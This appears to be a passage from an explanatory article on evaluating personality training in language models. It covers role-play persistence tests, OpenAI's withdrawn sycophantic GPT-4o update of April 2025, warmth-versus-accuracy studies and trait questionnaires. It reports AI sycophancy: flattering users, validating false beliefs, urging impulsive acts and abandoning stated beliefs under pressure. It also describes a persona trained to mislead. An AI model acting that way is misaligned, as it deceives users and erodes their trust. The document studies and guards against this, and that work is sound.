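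If a personality disappears as soon as a user tells the model to stop pretending, it was probably only a role. Maiya and colleagues therefore added instructions such as "Ignore any notions of role-play" to 500 prompts, and used a small classifier to predict which of the 11 personalities each response expressed. On average across the three models, the classifier did best on the fully trained versions. Models that were only given the constitution as an instruction often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants. Activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it writes, held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

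In another test, the original model answered a question, and the trained model had to continue after the user wrote "Tell me more". The classifier scored 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen, where 1 is perfect. Without the final stage of training, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen.

Persistence isn't always desirable. One of the eight instructions in the first test was "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style." A model that stays sarcastic after that passes the test even though it ignored the user's request. A developer should test reasonable requests about tone separately and require the model to follow them. The classifier also has no category for an ordinary assistant, so it assigns even a bland response to one of the personalities.

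GLM 4.5 Air judged which of two responses was more coherent, and the researchers kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order. The fully trained Llama beat its prompted version in 89 per cent of comparisons and the trained Qwen in 93 per cent, but the figure for Gemma was only 57 per cent, possibly because prompted Gemma exaggerated less. The three trained models beat their steered versions in 78 to 94 per cent of comparisons. None of these comparisons included the original model, so they can't show whether the new personality made responses less coherent.

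GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge. If it interprets "loving" oddly, the student will learn that interpretation and then score well for showing it. Maiya and colleagues warn that their model-based judging may be biased and circular, and say that adding human raters and other judges would strengthen the findings.

The benchmarks avoid this problem because they have correct answers. The researchers tested three of the personalities on five benchmarks, which cover common misconceptions, everyday reasoning, science and general knowledge. They conclude that only the misaligned personality caused notable losses, but their results for TruthfulQA, the test of misconceptions, show an exception.

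| Personality | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.9% | 54.7% | 43.9% |
| Flourishing | 42.9% | 47.9% | 44.5% |
| Loving | 45.4% | 47.4% | 46.6% |
| Misaligned | 34.1% | 35.6% | 35.8% |

Qwen lost about seven points with each of the two well-meaning personalities, much more than the 1.2-point standard error of each score. Its score on WinoGrande, a reasoning test, rose by more than ten points, so an average over all five benchmarks would have hidden the loss. The misaligned models' low scores may count as success, because giving misleading information was part of their constitution.

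### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had many ways to test a change of personality when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025, but it still had to withdraw the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive and effective. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

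The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts before release, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the positive results, and it released the model because users had liked it.

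The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's definition of success lacked a measured limit on sycophancy as a side effect. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the release process included no test for it, so there was no result that could block the launch. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied partly on user feedback, which was also used in training. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and the same kind of ratings will then make that model look like an improvement. OpenAI also says that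 it focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Checking a behavioural invariant might have exposed the problem. One such invariant is that the model should give a business plan the same verdict whether or not the user claims to have written it.

OpenAI said afterwards that problems with personality, reliability or deception could block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process and planned to let users opt in to early testing. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

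Users can become very attached to a model's personality. Lambert recalls in *An Introduction to Character Training* that user protests led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying users within about a day of replacing it with GPT-5 in August 2025. There was another backlash when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Such attachment is a good reason to change a personality carefully, but it doesn't show that the model gives good advice.

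### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

The first section described five models that became warmer and made more mistakes. GPT-4o produced their training data by rewriting 3,667 chatbot responses. Its instructions, which appear in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), were to write in the voice of the user's closest and most supportive friend and to validate the user's feelings.

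In the final version, Ibrahim and colleagues report that error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In one example from the preprint, a user asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat. A warm Llama model replied that it was "so glad" the user had reached out and said that many products can contain hidden meat.

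The warm models' extra errors could have come from fine-tuning in general. To check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The warm models also wrote shorter responses, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

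Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the study lacked the most direct control, training on the same responses without rewriting them. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models with about eight billion parameters on both plain and warm versions. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on three tests that both studies used.

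| Test | Llama, plain | Llama, warm | Qwen, plain | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, plain | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Trivia | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Medicine | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

On average, plain training lowered test scores by 6.3 points and warm training lowered them by 5.9. This apparent lack of effect from warmth depends heavily on DeepSeek. For the other two models, the average drop is 5.0 points with plain training and 6.2 with warm. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the decline to a mismatch between the training data, which consists of long conversations, and the tests, which consist of single questions.

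Their result weakens the original conclusion without overturning it. They used almost ten times as many conversations, and their models were much smaller than those in the cold-training experiment, so ordinary fine-tuning may have done more damage. They also used multiple-choice questions for misconceptions and medicine, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers. A warm model may pick the right option in an exam but still avoid contradicting someone in conversation. To settle the question, somebody would need to train larger models on the plain responses and test them with free-text questions.

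A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that applying warmth everywhere does have a drawback. They collected 4,803 prompts closer to the test tasks and wrote two sets of responses. One set was always warm, while the other was direct about mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional about medicine, and warm when someone needed emotional support. They tested whether the models would contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure. The always-warm versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek scored 27, 22 and 55 per cent for honesty, compared with 42, 51 and 62 per cent for the versions with varied tones. Neither approach was better on every test, and both versions of Llama gave the sycophantic answer more than 90 per cent of the time in another test.

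Prompting may offer a better compromise between reducing sycophancy and acknowledging users' feelings. *FIGS* (2026) scores sycophancy separately from failure to acknowledge feelings appropriately. A prompt that asked for proportionate warmth and firmness under pressure cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate from 27.4 to 8.2 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4 to 24.9 per cent. Neither model became worse at acknowledging feelings. A purely factual prompt cut Gemini's sycophancy rate by another 17.5 percentage points, but Gemini failed to acknowledge feelings more often, by 40.9 points. A single score that treated all agreement as sycophancy would have favoured the factual prompt.

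The measure of warmth also needs checking. Ibrahim and colleagues used a program that calculates whether a text is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues had people rate the empathy of individual responses, then used the ratings to work out which of two responses to the same question was more empathetic. The program's results matched these rankings only 31 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-4o. Empathy and warmth differ slightly, and human raters had separately confirmed that the warm models seemed warmer, so the original finding doesn't depend on the program. But a developer who relied on the program alone could easily misjudge a model.

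### Does a model have a stable character?

Words like "warm" and "agreeable" may not describe anything stable in a model. Psychologists often measure such traits in people with questionnaires. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models questionnaires of this kind and then tested their behaviour. About 24 per cent of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those went in the direction expected from research on people, which is about what chance would produce. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but hardly affected how often it gave in to a user's opinion about a moral dilemma.

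*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes models that endorse thinking before acting but often recommend impulsive actions. *ActTraitBench* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to agree with contradictory statements about themselves, and that even leading models often answer inconsistently when given the same questionnaire again.

But questionnaires predict human behaviour poorly too. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports that people's self-reports correlate with their behaviour at only about 0 to 0.20 in areas such as self-control and risk-taking. The problem might therefore be asking about broad traits. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions in a particular task, such as how carefully they meant to play a card game. When the task took place in the same conversation, these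 answers predicted risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty with an average correlation of 0.40. The best correlations for broad personality traits were 0.06 to 0.07.

When the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy. The models had apparently behaved consistently because they could still see their earlier answers. Giving them a persona made their self-reports more consistent between conversations, but didn't make their behaviour match those reports. A developer will therefore learn very little about whether a newly trained model flatters people by asking it.

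The best way to tell whether a change of personality worked is to test behaviour directly, which doesn't require a theory of the model's character. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) counts how often a model chooses the option that would be best for someone with a fixed dislike of risk. Training that made models cautious with money also made Gemma models more cautious with computing time and, to a lesser extent, with lives and other people's money. Qwen models took on the character much less readily. These results show how far the trained tendency extends, which a label such as "cautious" can't. Training also changed some related preferences, which may be side effects.

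Behavioural tests need a baseline from before training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a small OpenAI model learned rules about honesty and avoiding harm, but it already partly followed them, which made the effect of training harder to see. The researchers therefore included rules about cheese and favouring America, preferences the model did not have beforehand.

Tests of single replies can also miss changes that develop during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a model's default personality to a direction in its internal activity and reports that some ordinary conversations can make the model drift away from that personality. A developer who wants a warm but honest assistant should therefore test it late in long conversations, when a user may have repeated the same false belief several times.
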